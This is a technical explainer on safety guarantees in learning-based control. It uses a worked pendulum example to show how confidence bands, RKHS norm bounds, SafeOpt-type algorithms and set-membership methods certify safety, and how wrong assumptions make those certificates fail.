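Suppose the data give a confidence interval of 1.1 to 1.3 for a. In the worst case, a = 1.3, full force can just hold a tilt of 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 degrees, so the certified set for invariance is |x| ≤ 1.67. For every a in the interval, the policy u = −1.2x, capped at the motor's limit, shrinks every non-zero tilt strictly inside that set, so the interior is also a certified region of attraction.

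If a is 1.4, full force can hold the rod only up to 1.25 degrees. A rod released at 1.5 degrees goes to 1.6, 1.74, 1.94, 2.21, 2.59 and 3.13, so it passes the limit at the sixth step even with the motor at full force throughout. Both certificates covered 1.5 degrees, so both fail. Asking only for invariance would not have helped, because the two certified sets have the same edge and rely on the same band.

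The mistake is detectable after one step, because the rod's tilt is 1.6 degrees and the interval allows at most 1.45. But the motor is already at full force, so the controller has no better input to switch to.

A certificate can be correct even if the interval does not contain the true value of a. If a is 1.32, it lies outside the interval, but full force can still hold a tilt of 1.56 degrees, so a rod released at 1.5 degrees is safe. That tilt is unsafe only if a is above 4/3. So δ is an upper limit on the chance of a false certificate, and the actual chance may be much smaller.

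### Two pendulums, one record

A cleverer rule could not avoid false certificates altogether, at least with Gaussian measurement noise. The pendulum allows a short proof (a worked illustration, not a published theorem).

An experimenter makes n trials. In each one they set the rod to a known tilt x_i, apply an input u_i that may depend on earlier readings, and read the next tilt with an error:

y_i = a·x_i + u_i + ε_i

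The dynamics are deterministic, but the sensor has independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation s. For a given a, the probability density of the whole record is a product of n factors, one for each error y_i − a·x_i − u_i. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so the product is positive for every record and every a. Any set of records that has positive probability under a = 1.2 therefore also has positive probability under a = 1.4, and vice versa.

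If a rule based on the record sometimes certifies a tilt of 1.5 degrees when a is 1.2, it also sometimes certifies that tilt when a is 1.4, where the certificate is false. A rule that never issues a false certificate therefore cannot certify the tilt in either case, however many trials the experimenter runs.

The same is true of every other non-zero tilt x, since a factor above 1 + 0.5/|x| makes it unsafe. Without further knowledge of a, 0 is the only tilt that is certain to be safe.

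The error can still be very rare. Suppose every trial starts at 1 degree and s is 0.2. After 16 trials, the average estimate of a has a standard deviation of 0.05, and an interval extending two standard deviations on either side of that average contains a in about 95% of records. The rule certifies 1.5 degrees whenever the upper end of the interval is at most 4/3. The table shows how often this happens.

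| True a | Is 1.5 degrees safe? | Certified after 16 trials | Certified after 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | yes | 75% | 99.96% |
| 1.34 | no | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1.4 | no | 0.04% | 0.00015% |

More data make errors much less common at a = 1.4 but hardly change the error rate at a = 1.34. Just above 4/3, the rule is wrong in about 2.3% of records regardless of the number of trials, because its safety margin shrinks as fast as the uncertainty.

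Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, state the same limit for a related problem. They write that if the noise distribution is unbounded, no amount of past data allows any conclusion with probability 1.

### Exact readings leave the gaps open

With a perfect sensor, a single trial at a non-zero tilt determines a exactly, since a = (y − u)/x. This works because the pendulum's only unknown is a number. When the unknown is a function, exact readings determine it only at the points visited.

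Suppose that the controller has exact readings at finitely many tilts, all consistent with x⁺ = 1.2x + u, and that the reading closest to 1.5 degrees is 0.1 degrees away. The readings fit equally well with a second system that follows the same equation except within 0.1 degrees of 1.5, where the next tilt has an extra bump that rises from zero at the edges to 1.3 degrees in the middle. In this system, even full force takes the rod from 1.5 degrees to 1.8 + 1.3 − 0.5 = 2.6 degrees, and it cannot recover beyond 2.5. Since the two systems produce identical data, any rule based on the data gives the same answer for both.

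The designer needs an assumption to exclude the bump. The bump's slope is 13, so assuming a Lipschitz constant of 12 or less for the unknown part would be enough. The readings determine only how wide the gaps between them are, so the designer has to know already how much the unknown part can change within a gap.

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) points out that, for the same reason, someone who knew nothing about the dynamics could not safely start the system anywhere.

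### What the learner must know before the first action

Schiffer and Janson study how a learner can keep a position within limits at low cost when the system is

x⁺ = ax + bu + w

with a and b unknown and w a random disturbance. They observe that without prior knowledge no first action is safe for all values of a and b. (Strictly, their system starts at position 0, where doing nothing keeps the expected next position at 0 whatever a and b are. But the noise then moves it off 0, and from there the statement holds.)

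Schiffer and Janson therefore assume that the learner knows intervals for a and b and has an initial controller that keeps the expected position slightly inside the limits. They say that, apart from a margin that vanishes over long runs, having this controller is equivalent to being able to identify even one safe controller. As far as they know, nobody has worked out exactly how much prior information safe learning needs.

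Suppose that, for the pendulum, a is 1.2, the readings are exact, and the designer knows the motor's strength but not its polarity (which way round its wires are). If the polarity is known, the safe range ends at 2.5 degrees. If it isn't, the controller must first use a step to make a tiny test push. From 2 degrees, the rod drifts to about 2.4 during the test, and full force in the correct direction can still bring it back. From 2.2 degrees, it would drift to 2.64. To stay under 2.5, the motor would have to push inward immediately, but whichever input the controller chooses, there is a polarity under which the push goes the wrong way or is too weak. Not knowing the polarity therefore cuts the safe range to about 2.08 degrees, and nothing the controller learns later can restore it.

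With enough prior knowledge, learning can add fairly little to the cost of control. Schiffer and Janson compare the learner's total cost over T steps with that of the best controller in a broad class, chosen with knowledge of a and b. The difference grows like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, or like √T if the noise is strong enough to carry the system across the safe region.

The safety requirement causes the faster rate because a safe controller has to depart from a simple proportional rule near the limits, and these departures let the learner tell a and b apart.

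Even in these theorems, the learner is safe only with high probability. The chance of a violation shrinks faster than 1/T but is not zero, whereas the controller it is compared with must be safe with probability 1. Schiffer and Janson call this mismatch slightly unfair but necessary, because a learner that had to be safe with probability 1 could not use anything it had learned.

*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) also characterises a fundamental limit beyond which a controller has too little information or too few samples to produce a safe action.

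### How wide the band has to be

For Gaussian processes, the usual source for the width of the band is a theorem that Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved for a different purpose, finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays within βσ of the prediction at all points and after any number of measurements, where

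β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. If the kernel gives two points a correlation of κ, the function's values there can differ by at most B√(2 − 2κ), which is 0.63B for κ = 0.8.
- R is the noise level. Large errors must be about as rare as under a Gaussian with standard deviation R, or rarer. Any zero-mean noise that stays between −R and R qualifies.
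- γ is the maximum information gain, the most that the measurements taken so far could have revealed about the function if someone had placed them as well as possible. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions it grows only like (ln t)^(d+1) with the number of measurements t.
- δ is the permitted chance that the band misses the function somewhere, at some time.

The proof splits the prediction error into two parts. The first exists even without noise, because there are only finitely many data points, and is at most Bσ. The second comes from noise and is at most σ times the remaining part of the formula, except with probability δ. So δ accounts only for the noise, not for the possibility that B is wrong.

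Some made-up numbers show how much that matters. Suppose B = 1, R = 0.1 and γ = 5. With δ = 0.05, β is 1.42. Lowering δ to one in a million raises β only to 1.63, so making the failure chance 50,000 times smaller widens the band by about 14%. But if the function's norm is really 10, the theorem requires a β of more than 10, and it no longer guarantees any limit on the failure chance of a band with β = 1.63.

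Data can show that B is too small, but not that it is large enough. If exact readings at two points with correlation 0.8 differ by 2, the norm must be at least 2/0.63 ≈ 3.2, which rules out B = 1. But for any B, adding a tall enough bump between the measured points, as on the pendulum, raises the norm above B without changing the data.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) consider the need to know a bound on the norm a central obstacle to real-world use, because engineers can hardly derive one from what they know. Newer confidence bounds, such as those in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024), are narrower but still assume a norm of at most B.

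Values of β from different theorems are hard to compare because each is paired with a different σ. Chowdhury and Gopalan compute σ as if the noise variance were slightly above 1, although in the example it could be as low as 0.01. If the controller measures the same point n times, their σ falls like 1/√(n + 1), and narrowing the band to ±0.1 takes about 200 measurements. Fiedler and colleagues point out a formula that uses the actual noise variance and replaces γ with a quantity computed from the measured points. The formula follows from results in a 2012 doctoral thesis. In the same example its β is about 4.7, more than three times as large, but its σ is so much smaller that about 22 measurements are enough. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a version with a larger constant in front of the square root, which gives a β of 2.2 with the numbers above.

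### Probability of what?

In all of these theorems, the unknown function is fixed and the data are random. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the probability concerns the process that generates the data, not the function. "95%" means that if someone repeated the whole experiment on the same system many times, the band would contain the true function in at least 95% of the repetitions. It is not the probability that a particular system is safe given the data already collected.

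The share of certificates that are false can be much larger than the chance that an unsafe pendulum gets certified. Suppose a workshop tests 1,000 pendulums with the 16-trial rule above. 100 are safe, with a growth factor of 1.2, and 900 have a factor of 1.34, for which 1.5 degrees is unsafe. The rule correctly certifies about 75 of the safe pendulums and wrongly certifies 1.6% of the unsafe ones, or about 15, so roughly one certificate in six is false.

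Calculating the "one in six" requires knowing how many pendulums of each kind there are. This is a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior, a distribution over possible systems, and gives a probability for the system at hand given its data. The standard deviation of a Gaussian process is also a Bayesian quantity. Fisac and colleagues use this kind of probability when their filter estimates how likely the error range is to be correct, given all measurements so far.

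Users often want this answer, but its accuracy depends on the prior. If the workshop had wrongly assumed equal numbers of both kinds, it would have estimated that about 2% of certificates were false. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem avoids this dependence by assuming that the function is a fixed member of the RKHS with norm at most B. They describe the prior as only an aid to designing the algorithm.

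The bound must also hold at all states jointly with the stated probability, which the fixed β in the experiment of Berkenkamp and colleagues did not ensure. For the pendulum here, joint coverage is no harder to get than coverage at a single state, because the same a applies at every tilt and an interval that contains a gives a correct band at all of them. With a richer function, the bound can hold at one state and fail at another. An earlier theorem that Chowdhury and Gopalan improve on held only for a single, fixed point.

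If δ is the failure probability for the whole confidence band, it does not grow with the length of the run. If each step instead has an independent 0.001 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) addresses this problem with a controller that keeps the probability of long-term safety above a threshold at each step, whereas an ordinary invariance condition keeps the state inside a set.

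A system may face both kinds of chance. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) uses a separate number for each. It assumes known dynamics and a random disturbance with known limits but an unknown distribution, from which samples are available. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the samples, if the paper's procedure accepts a set of starting states, the system stays safe forever from each state in the set with probability at least 1 − ε.

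With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, an unlucky batch of samples can make the certificate false, and even under a correct certificate up to one run in twenty may fail. Despite the wording "if their procedure accepts", δ limits how often the procedure accepts wrongly, as in the workshop, not what share of the accepted sets are wrong, so a procedure that never accepted anything would satisfy the guarantee.

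### When random noise drives the system itself

So far the pendulum has moved deterministically and only the sensor has been noisy. If a random draught also pushes the rod, even perfect knowledge of a may not be enough to guarantee safety. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, note that a system with unbounded disturbances leaves any bounded set with probability 1 if it runs forever. Eventually a disturbance is large enough to push the system out in one step.

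How soon the pendulum exceeds its limit of 3 degrees depends on the strength of the draught. If the motor is strong enough to bring the expected next tilt to 0 at every step, the next tilt equals the latest push of the draught, and no controller can do better. If the draught is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the tilt exceeds the limit with probability 0.27% at each step. At ten steps a second, the probability of exceeding it at least once in 100 seconds is 93%. With a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the probability per step is two in a billion, and the rod would stay within the limit for 1.6 years on average.

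*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) describes a system in which even the best input has at least a 30% chance of failing at every step.

A robust invariant set is one that the system never leaves once inside, whatever disturbance occurs within given limits. Wu and colleagues prove that if a closed and bounded safe set contains no such set, the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1 from every starting state. They assume that the dynamics are continuous and that every disturbance within the limits has some chance of occurring, at least approximately.

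In the original pendulum, with a = 1.2 and the weak motor, a draught that pushes by at most 0.4 degrees lets the motor keep a rod that starts within 0.5 degrees of upright in that range forever. If the draught can push by up to 0.45 degrees, no robust invariant set exists, and the rod eventually falls under any continuous policy, even if strong pushes are extremely rare. For safety over an infinite time, the distribution of the draught matters less than its limits. Wu and colleagues use the samples only to add states from which the system probably reaches a robust invariant set in finite time.

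Without such limits, researchers settle for bounding the probability that the system leaves the set within a finite number of steps K, called the K-step exit probability. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* and *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) both take this approach. The latter notes that staying inside the set with certainty is not achievable for general unbounded noise.

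Cosner and colleagues obtain such a bound from a barrier function h that never exceeds some value M. In its simplest form, their theorem requires the average of h after the next step to be at least c·h(x), for a constant c between 0 and 1. Then

P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h(x₀)/M)·cᴷ

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a non-negative quantity ever exceeds a given level if the quantity never grows on average.

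For the pendulum with the strong motor and a draught of standard deviation 0.5, take h(x) = 9 − x². The average of h after one step is 8.75, so c = 8.75/9 ≈ 0.972. If the rod starts upright, the bound on the probability of exit within 10 steps is about 25%. With Gaussian noise, the actual probability is two in a hundred million. The bound is so much higher because it uses only the average of h, so it has to hold for every draught with that variance. For example, suppose the draught is usually still but kicks the rod by just over 3 degrees about once in 36 steps. Its standard deviation is also 0.5, but the exit probability is now almost exactly equal to the bound.

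A controller that knows the distribution can instead divide the permitted risk among the steps, as Schiffer and Janson describe. With the same Gaussian draught, a total risk of 5% over 1,000 steps requires a safety margin of about 2 degrees, which leaves ±0.97 degrees for the expected next tilt. Over a million steps this range shrinks to ±0.28 degrees, and at about 25 million steps it reaches zero.

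Convergence to the exact target is impossible under such noise as well, but weaker forms of stability can survive. One of them, as Schoellig and colleagues define it, bounds the average distance to the target:

E‖x_k − x̄‖ ≤ ω(‖x₀ − x̄‖, k) + ρ(total noise variance)

Here ω fades with time as before, and ρ is an increasing function with ρ(0) = 0. Suppose the motor has no limit, the policy is u = −0.7x and the Gaussian draught has a standard deviation of 0.5. The closed loop is then x⁺ = 0.5x + w, and the root-mean-square tilt settles at about 0.58 degrees. After that, the probability that the rod is beyond 3 degrees at any given moment is about two in ten million. The rod will eventually pass 3 degrees, so the set |x| ≤ 3 is not invariant, but after each excursion the expected tilt halves at every step. Stability in expectation therefore still describes the rod's behaviour after the first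 exit, when an invariance guarantee no longer holds.

This assumes the motor has no force limit. With the weak motor, even full force cannot, on average, stop the tilt from growing once it passes 2.5 degrees. At every step, a gust may throw the rod so far beyond that point that it will probably never return. Over an infinite run this happens with probability 1, and the mean squared tilt grows without bound. An unstable system with limited inputs and unbounded noise therefore loses both invariance and stability in expectation, even if the designer knows a exactly. The designer can still bound the probability of exit over a finite run.

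## How often do systems fail when the confidence bound is wrong?

In a large simulation study, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt, a popular method for safe Bayesian optimisation, with an invalid confidence band on 100 test functions. SafeOpt broke its safety limit in about 4% of runs on average, and in 29% of runs on the worst function.

SafeOpt tunes a controller's parameters by trial and error. An unknown function f gives every parameter setting a performance score. Each trial runs the controller with one setting and returns a noisy score, and SafeOpt must never try a setting whose true score lies below a threshold. It starts from settings known to be safe and fits a Gaussian process to the scores. It then uses the lower edge of the confidence band and a known limit on the slope of f to identify nearby settings that are also safe. If the lower edge at one setting is 0.6 above the threshold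 and the score changes by at most 2 per unit, every setting within 0.3 units is safe. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest band among the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set.

SafeOpt uses the same confidence band, μ ± βσ, that certifies regions of attraction and invariant sets, and the same theorems determine how large β must be. But SafeOpt has no dynamics between trials, so an unsafe setting affects only one trial, whereas a pendulum that leaves its viability kernel cannot return. The band also has to be right only where SafeOpt makes decisions, while an error at one state can invalidate the certificate for a whole set. The percentages below therefore show how bands go wrong, but they are not failure rates for state-space certificates.

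### Fixing β at 2

The β from the theorems is often too large for SafeOpt to explore at all, so programmers usually replace it with a constant. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation that used a valid β. They tested the constant 2, which Berkenkamp and colleagues also used in their pendulum experiment.

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band alone. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked on a fine grid whether the band contained the whole function. The band failed to contain it for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

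That standard deviation is too large to come from the noise. If every function had the same 27% failure rate, the counts would have a standard deviation of only about 45. So the failure rate must depend mostly on the function, with the band failing nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others.

The failure rate would probably have been lower if the check had covered only the interval from 0 to 1, where all the readings were taken, instead of −2 to 2. Far from the data, the prediction returns to 0 and σ to 1, so the band there covers values between −2 and 2 whatever the readings were. A function of norm 10 can reach values as high as 10, and if it exceeds 2 in that region, the band misses it every time.

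SafeOpt rarely relies on the band so far from its data, because it enlarges the safe set step by step. In a separate test, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2, again 10,000 times per function. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average value, so that some settings were safe and others were not. On the worst function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs tried an unsafe setting. Over all 100 functions, the average was 3.95%. (The counts 2,727 and 2,862 are similar only by coincidence, since one is an average over functions and the other a maximum.)

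A wrong confidence band does not necessarily cause an unsafe trial, because the function may fall outside the band at a setting that SafeOpt never considers, or may lie above the band rather than below it.

### A valid β, and two wrong norms

Fiedler and colleagues then computed β from the data and an assumed bound B on the RKHS norm, allowing a 1% chance of failure. The true norm was always 10. In the table, "final performance" is the true score of the setting that the model ranks best, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

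| Band | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5, too small | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20, too large | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

A valid band keeps the failure rate at or below the permitted 1% for each function separately. With B = 2.5, the rate on the worst function was 13 times that limit, so the band is invalid even though the average failure rate is below 1%.

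With the correct norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, although the guarantee would have permitted 10,000 unsafe ones. But nearly a third of the runs never started, and with twice the true norm, more than two thirds never did. A designer who is unsure of the norm therefore can't just choose a very large number. The invalid constant led to better final settings on average than the correct norm did, which gives engineers a reason to keep using it.

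### Why engineers cannot look up the norm

An engineer may know how quickly a motor responds or how noisy a sensor is, but such facts do not determine an RKHS norm. If f is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred at points x_i, with weights a_i, then

‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j κ(x_i, x_j)

This formula is exact, but it requires the function's weights, which are unknown when the function is unknown. One can also approximate the norm from exact function values at finitely many points, but in general this yields lower bounds, and safety requires an upper bound. For many common kernels, the norm can be read as a kind of energy that counts high frequencies more heavily, which gives a good intuition for which functions have large norms but doesn't give the norm's value.

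Knowing a function's maximum slope does not help to bound its norm either. One example, with the squared exponential kernel, is a long, regular ripple that completes one cycle every 6.3 length scales (the length scale is the distance over which a function modelled with the kernel is expected to change noticeably). A second ripple with a quarter of the height and four times the frequency has the same maximum slope, and an engineer could easily overlook it, but its norm is about ten times as large.

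Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known characterisations of the norm and found none that engineers could use to derive an upper bound from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. Engineers also can't find the norm by experiment before the safe phase begins, because those experiments would have to be safe too.

The function may also be most irregular near the edge of stability. Suppose that the policy u = −px controls the pendulum x⁺ = 1.2x + u without a motor limit. The pendulum starts at a tilt of 1 degree, and the score is minus the size of the tilt after 100 steps. With p = 0.25, the tilt shrinks by 5% per step and ends at 0.006 degrees. With p = 0.15, it grows by 5% per step, and the formula gives 132 degrees. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* to explain why they expect large norms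 in unsafe regions. A single norm for the whole parameter space has to cover those regions, even though the algorithm should never enter them.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms as long as that safety depends on a numerical norm bound. They propose LoSBO, whose safety relies instead on bounds on the slope and the noise.

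### Estimating the norm from data

Another response is to keep the norm but estimate it during learning, as *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) does. The norm of the Gaussian process's mean is easy to compute, but in their experiments it approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, so using it directly would make the band too narrow. PACSBO instead trains a neural network on artificial functions with known norms to predict the true norm from the norm of the mean and the density of the data.

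The algorithm then compares this prediction with the norms of many random functions that fit the readings so far. The bound has to be at least their average norm plus a margin to account for drawing only finitely many functions. In one example with a true norm of 1, the bound had to exceed 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

This approach replaces the known norm bound with the assumption that the random functions have, on average, at least the norm of the unknown function f. The designer still has to guess how irregular f can be when choosing the range of the random functions' weights. The assumption can fail, for instance if the true norm is very large, there are few readings and the weight range is too small.

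Tokmak and colleagues compared PACSBO with SafeOpt on functions of norm 2. With a norm bound of 10, SafeOpt stayed safe but explored more slowly than PACSBO, and with a bound of 0.4 it tried unsafe settings. PACSBO stayed safe even with a similarly optimistic range for its random weights, because it could still use the neural network's estimate. But Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that such small weights make the statistical guarantee almost meaningless.

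The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues replaces the average with a ranking. At each step, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings, sorts them by norm, discards some of the largest and uses the largest remaining norm as its bound. With the settings from the experiments, it may discard nearly 80. The new assumption is that the norm of the unknown function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. In that case, the bound is large enough with probability at least 90%. (This statement itself holds with 99% confidence, because an unlucky set of random functions could give too small a bound.)

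Tokmak and colleagues concede that this essentially puts them in a Bayesian setting. A real machine has one fixed performance function, and nobody can draw others from whatever process produced it. The assumption is easier to interpret than the one in PACSBO, but an engineer can't check it by inspecting the machine.

The method's whole learning algorithm is also proved safe, whereas the PACSBO paper gave a guarantee only for the norm estimate. The risk that the norm estimate is too low adds to the risk from noisy readings. With the settings used in the experiments, the probability that all trials are safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The guarantee therefore allows failure in up to about 11% of runs, compared with 1% for SafeOpt with the same noise setting and a correct norm bound.

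In practice, the estimates did better than this. In a test on 200 random functions with norms between 1 and 10, the algorithm underestimated the norm twice. But the test functions were random sums of kernels, much like the functions the algorithm generates for its estimate, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of functions.

On a function of norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with a bound of 1 and missed the optimum with a bound of 25. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. Tokmak and colleagues also trained policies for six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a walking ant. They then changed each simulation, for example by adding wind for the lander, and used the algorithm to correct the policy's actions by a constant amount. The algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt failed frequently with a small bound,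 including by crashing the lander, and mostly explored too little or stopped early with a large one.

Part of the improvement came from local norms. The algorithm looks for the next trial in small cubes around settings it has already tried, and estimates a separate norm for each cube. Rough regions elsewhere then no longer widen the band, and the algorithm can use a finer grid within each cube. The finer grid matters most with many parameters. In the two largest tasks, with six and eight parameters, SafeOpt hardly explored even with a small norm because its grid was too coarse.

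### Wrong length scales

Even a correct norm bound is valid only for the kernel it refers to. Like the overly smooth kernel described earlier, a length scale that is too long shrinks σ without new information, which makes the band too narrow.

Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with Matérn kernels, a common choice for moderately smooth functions. They set the length scale four times too long and kept the norm bound and other settings correct. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function can't have a lower failure rate than the average. Both are far above the permitted 1%. A length scale five times too short mainly made the algorithm perform worse. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel, with the correct length scale, made almost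 no difference to performance.

With a squared exponential kernel, choosing too long a length scale can make every finite norm bound invalid, because a function in the RKHS of a shorter length scale may not belong to the RKHS of the longer one.

Users usually choose the length scale that makes the observed data most probable. With little data, short and long length scales can fit almost equally well, so the best-fitting one may be much too long. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2022) replaces the single value with a range. The method updates a prior distribution over length scales with the data, then finds a range that contains, say, 95% of the updated probability. Its band uses σ for the shortest length scale in that range, multiplied by a factor large enough to cover the bands for all the others.

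Capone and colleagues now assume that the unknown function f is drawn at random from a Gaussian process whose length scales are drawn from the chosen prior. They see no similarly direct way to narrow down the length scales if f is a fixed function with a bounded norm. Their guarantee is therefore averaged over functions that are plausible under the prior, and it doesn't repair the guarantee of Chowdhury and Gopalan.

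The theorem's multiplier is too large to use. It includes a factor that grows, for each input dimension, with the ratio between the longest and shortest plausible length scales. If that ratio is 2, the factor is about 1.4 for one input and about 1,400 for 21 inputs. Another part of the formula depends on the readings. With 100 readings of size 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it contributes 200 before that factor applies.

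The experiments therefore set β to 2 and keep only the shorter length scale from the theory. The paper's formulas multiply σ by the square root of β, so the band extends about 1.4 standard deviations in each direction. The table shows how often readings at new test points fell outside the band. The "averaged" model combines predictions made with many plausible length scales.

| Data set | Training points | Shortest plausible length scale | Best-fitting length scale | Averaged |
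|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 1,000 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Boston house prices | 50 | 19% | 41% | 36% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 35% | 48% | 44% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 8% | 98% | 76% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 1% | 97% | not computed |

The new band missed fewer points in every row, and far fewer on the robot arm. More data did not fix the ordinary model on the arm, and on the house prices every method missed more points with 450 training points than with 50. These rates are per test point, so even a 1% rate means the band failed to cover all the test data at once. Some misses may come from noise in the test readings, because the band is meant to contain the function, not the noisy values.

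Capone and colleagues also used their band to control a simulated one-link robot arm, with only 10 data points. The goal was the strict kind, requiring the arm to converge to within a fixed distance of its target. The controller in their theorem achieves this by pushing harder in states where the model is uncertain. In 100 simulations from random starting states, the controller reached the required accuracy with the new band but not with the ordinary or averaged models.

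### What happened on real machines

Fiedler and colleagues cite reported successes with constants that don't guarantee a valid confidence bound, including quadrotor controllers with β = 2 and GoSafe, a robot learning method, with β = 3. They accept that such a constant can be a useful heuristic.

These successes are compatible with the simulated failures. If each run failed independently at the 3.95% rate from the simulations, ten runs would all be safe about two times in three. The functions on real machines may also be easier than the random ones, given how much the failure rate varied between functions. If engineers find a good constant by trial and error, its later success doesn't show that the same method would have been safe from the first trial.

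The two methods that estimate the norm, PACSBO and its successor, have also worked on hardware. Each tuned two parameters of a controller that balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a rotating arm that has to keep it upright. PACSBO ran 15 trials and its successor ran 30, with no failures in either experiment. The successor also improved the controller's performance considerably.

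A single run of 30 safe trials is weak evidence about rare failures. If each trial had an independent 5% chance of failing, all 30 would still be safe about one time in five. The hardware runs show that the algorithms can learn something useful on a real machine without an obvious safety problem, but they can't confirm a failure rate of 1%.

Fiedler and colleagues infer from the simulations and the reported successes that SafeOpt-type algorithms behave cautiously in practice but do not enforce hard safety limits. Caution may be enough for a robot that survives a fall, and accepting a few crashes can even lead to a better policy because the robot can explore more aggressively. But SafeOpt-type algorithms have also been used in medical treatment, where an unsafe trial can harm a patient.

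## What would make the guarantee deterministic, and at what cost?

A guarantee becomes deterministic if the designer can put hard limits on both the noise and the unknown function, and then chooses actions that are safe for every function that fits the data and those limits. Control engineers call this approach set membership. It has no failure probability δ, because the certificate holds for every data set the limits allow. But the certified set may be smaller or even empty, and a wrong limit can make the certificate fail every time instead of rarely.

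The earlier proof that noisy readings never rule out a dangerous pendulum assumed that errors could be any size. If an error can never exceed E, a single reading rules out every model under which that reading would require an error larger than E.

### One reading and two limits

Suppose a sensor measures an unknown function g at x and returns y, with an error of at most E. Then g(x) lies between y − E and y + E. If g also changes by at most L per unit of distance, its value at another point x′ differs from g(x) by at most L|x − x′|. Adding the two limits gives

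y − E − L|x − x′| ≤ g(x′) ≤ y + E + L|x − x′|

With several readings, g(x′) has to satisfy all of these inequalities, so the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound count.

Take the pendulum with the weak motor and an unknown friction term g:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + g(x), with −0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5 and |x| ≤ 3

Suppose that friction acts the same way on both sides of upright, that L is 0.1 per degree, and that E is 0.05. A reading at 1 degree gives y = −0.1. At 2 degrees, g must then lie between −0.25 and 0.05. In the worst case, full force can hold the rod out to about 2.17 degrees, so the certified set ends there. A second reading, taken inside that set at 2 degrees, gives y = −0.15 and extends the set to 2.67 degrees. Both certificates hold for every friction term and every sensor error within the limits.

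Suppose instead that L is too low, and g actually rises by 0.3 per degree beyond 1 degree. The first reading looks the same, and the certified set still ends at about 2.17 degrees. But a rod released at 2 degrees with the motor at full force goes to 2.1, 2.25, 2.48, 2.81 and 3.32, so it passes the limit at the fifth step. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because for any sensor error within ±0.05 the certified set reaches at least 2 degrees, while the true viability kernel ends at 1.8. The certificate is therefore false for every data set, whereas a valid 95% confidence band fails for at most 5% of them.

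A second reading, taken at 2 degrees, would reveal the mistake. The sensor would show about 0.2, which requires g to be at least 0.15 there, while the first reading allows at most 0.05. No function with L = 0.1 fits both readings. But by the time the experimenter takes the second one, the rod is already outside the true kernel. As with the RKHS norm, data can never confirm a slope limit, although it can refute one.

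### Learning a linear system safely, or proving that nobody can

Ahmadi and colleagues apply the same idea to a system x⁺ = Ax with n state variables and an unknown matrix A. The designer knows that A lies in a set of matrices described by linear inequalities, and the safety region has flat sides. The designer chooses a starting state, observes one step and then resets the system. A starting state is safe if the next state lies in the region for every matrix that fits the prior knowledge and all observations so far.

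A computer can check this condition, which covers infinitely many matrices, with one linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints). For a given starting state and side of the region, finding the matrix that pushes the state furthest towards that side is also a linear program. Its maximum equals the minimum of a second linear program, called the dual. The computer therefore searches for a starting state and, for each side, a dual solution whose value is within the limit. Each such solution proves that no remaining matrix can push the state over that side.

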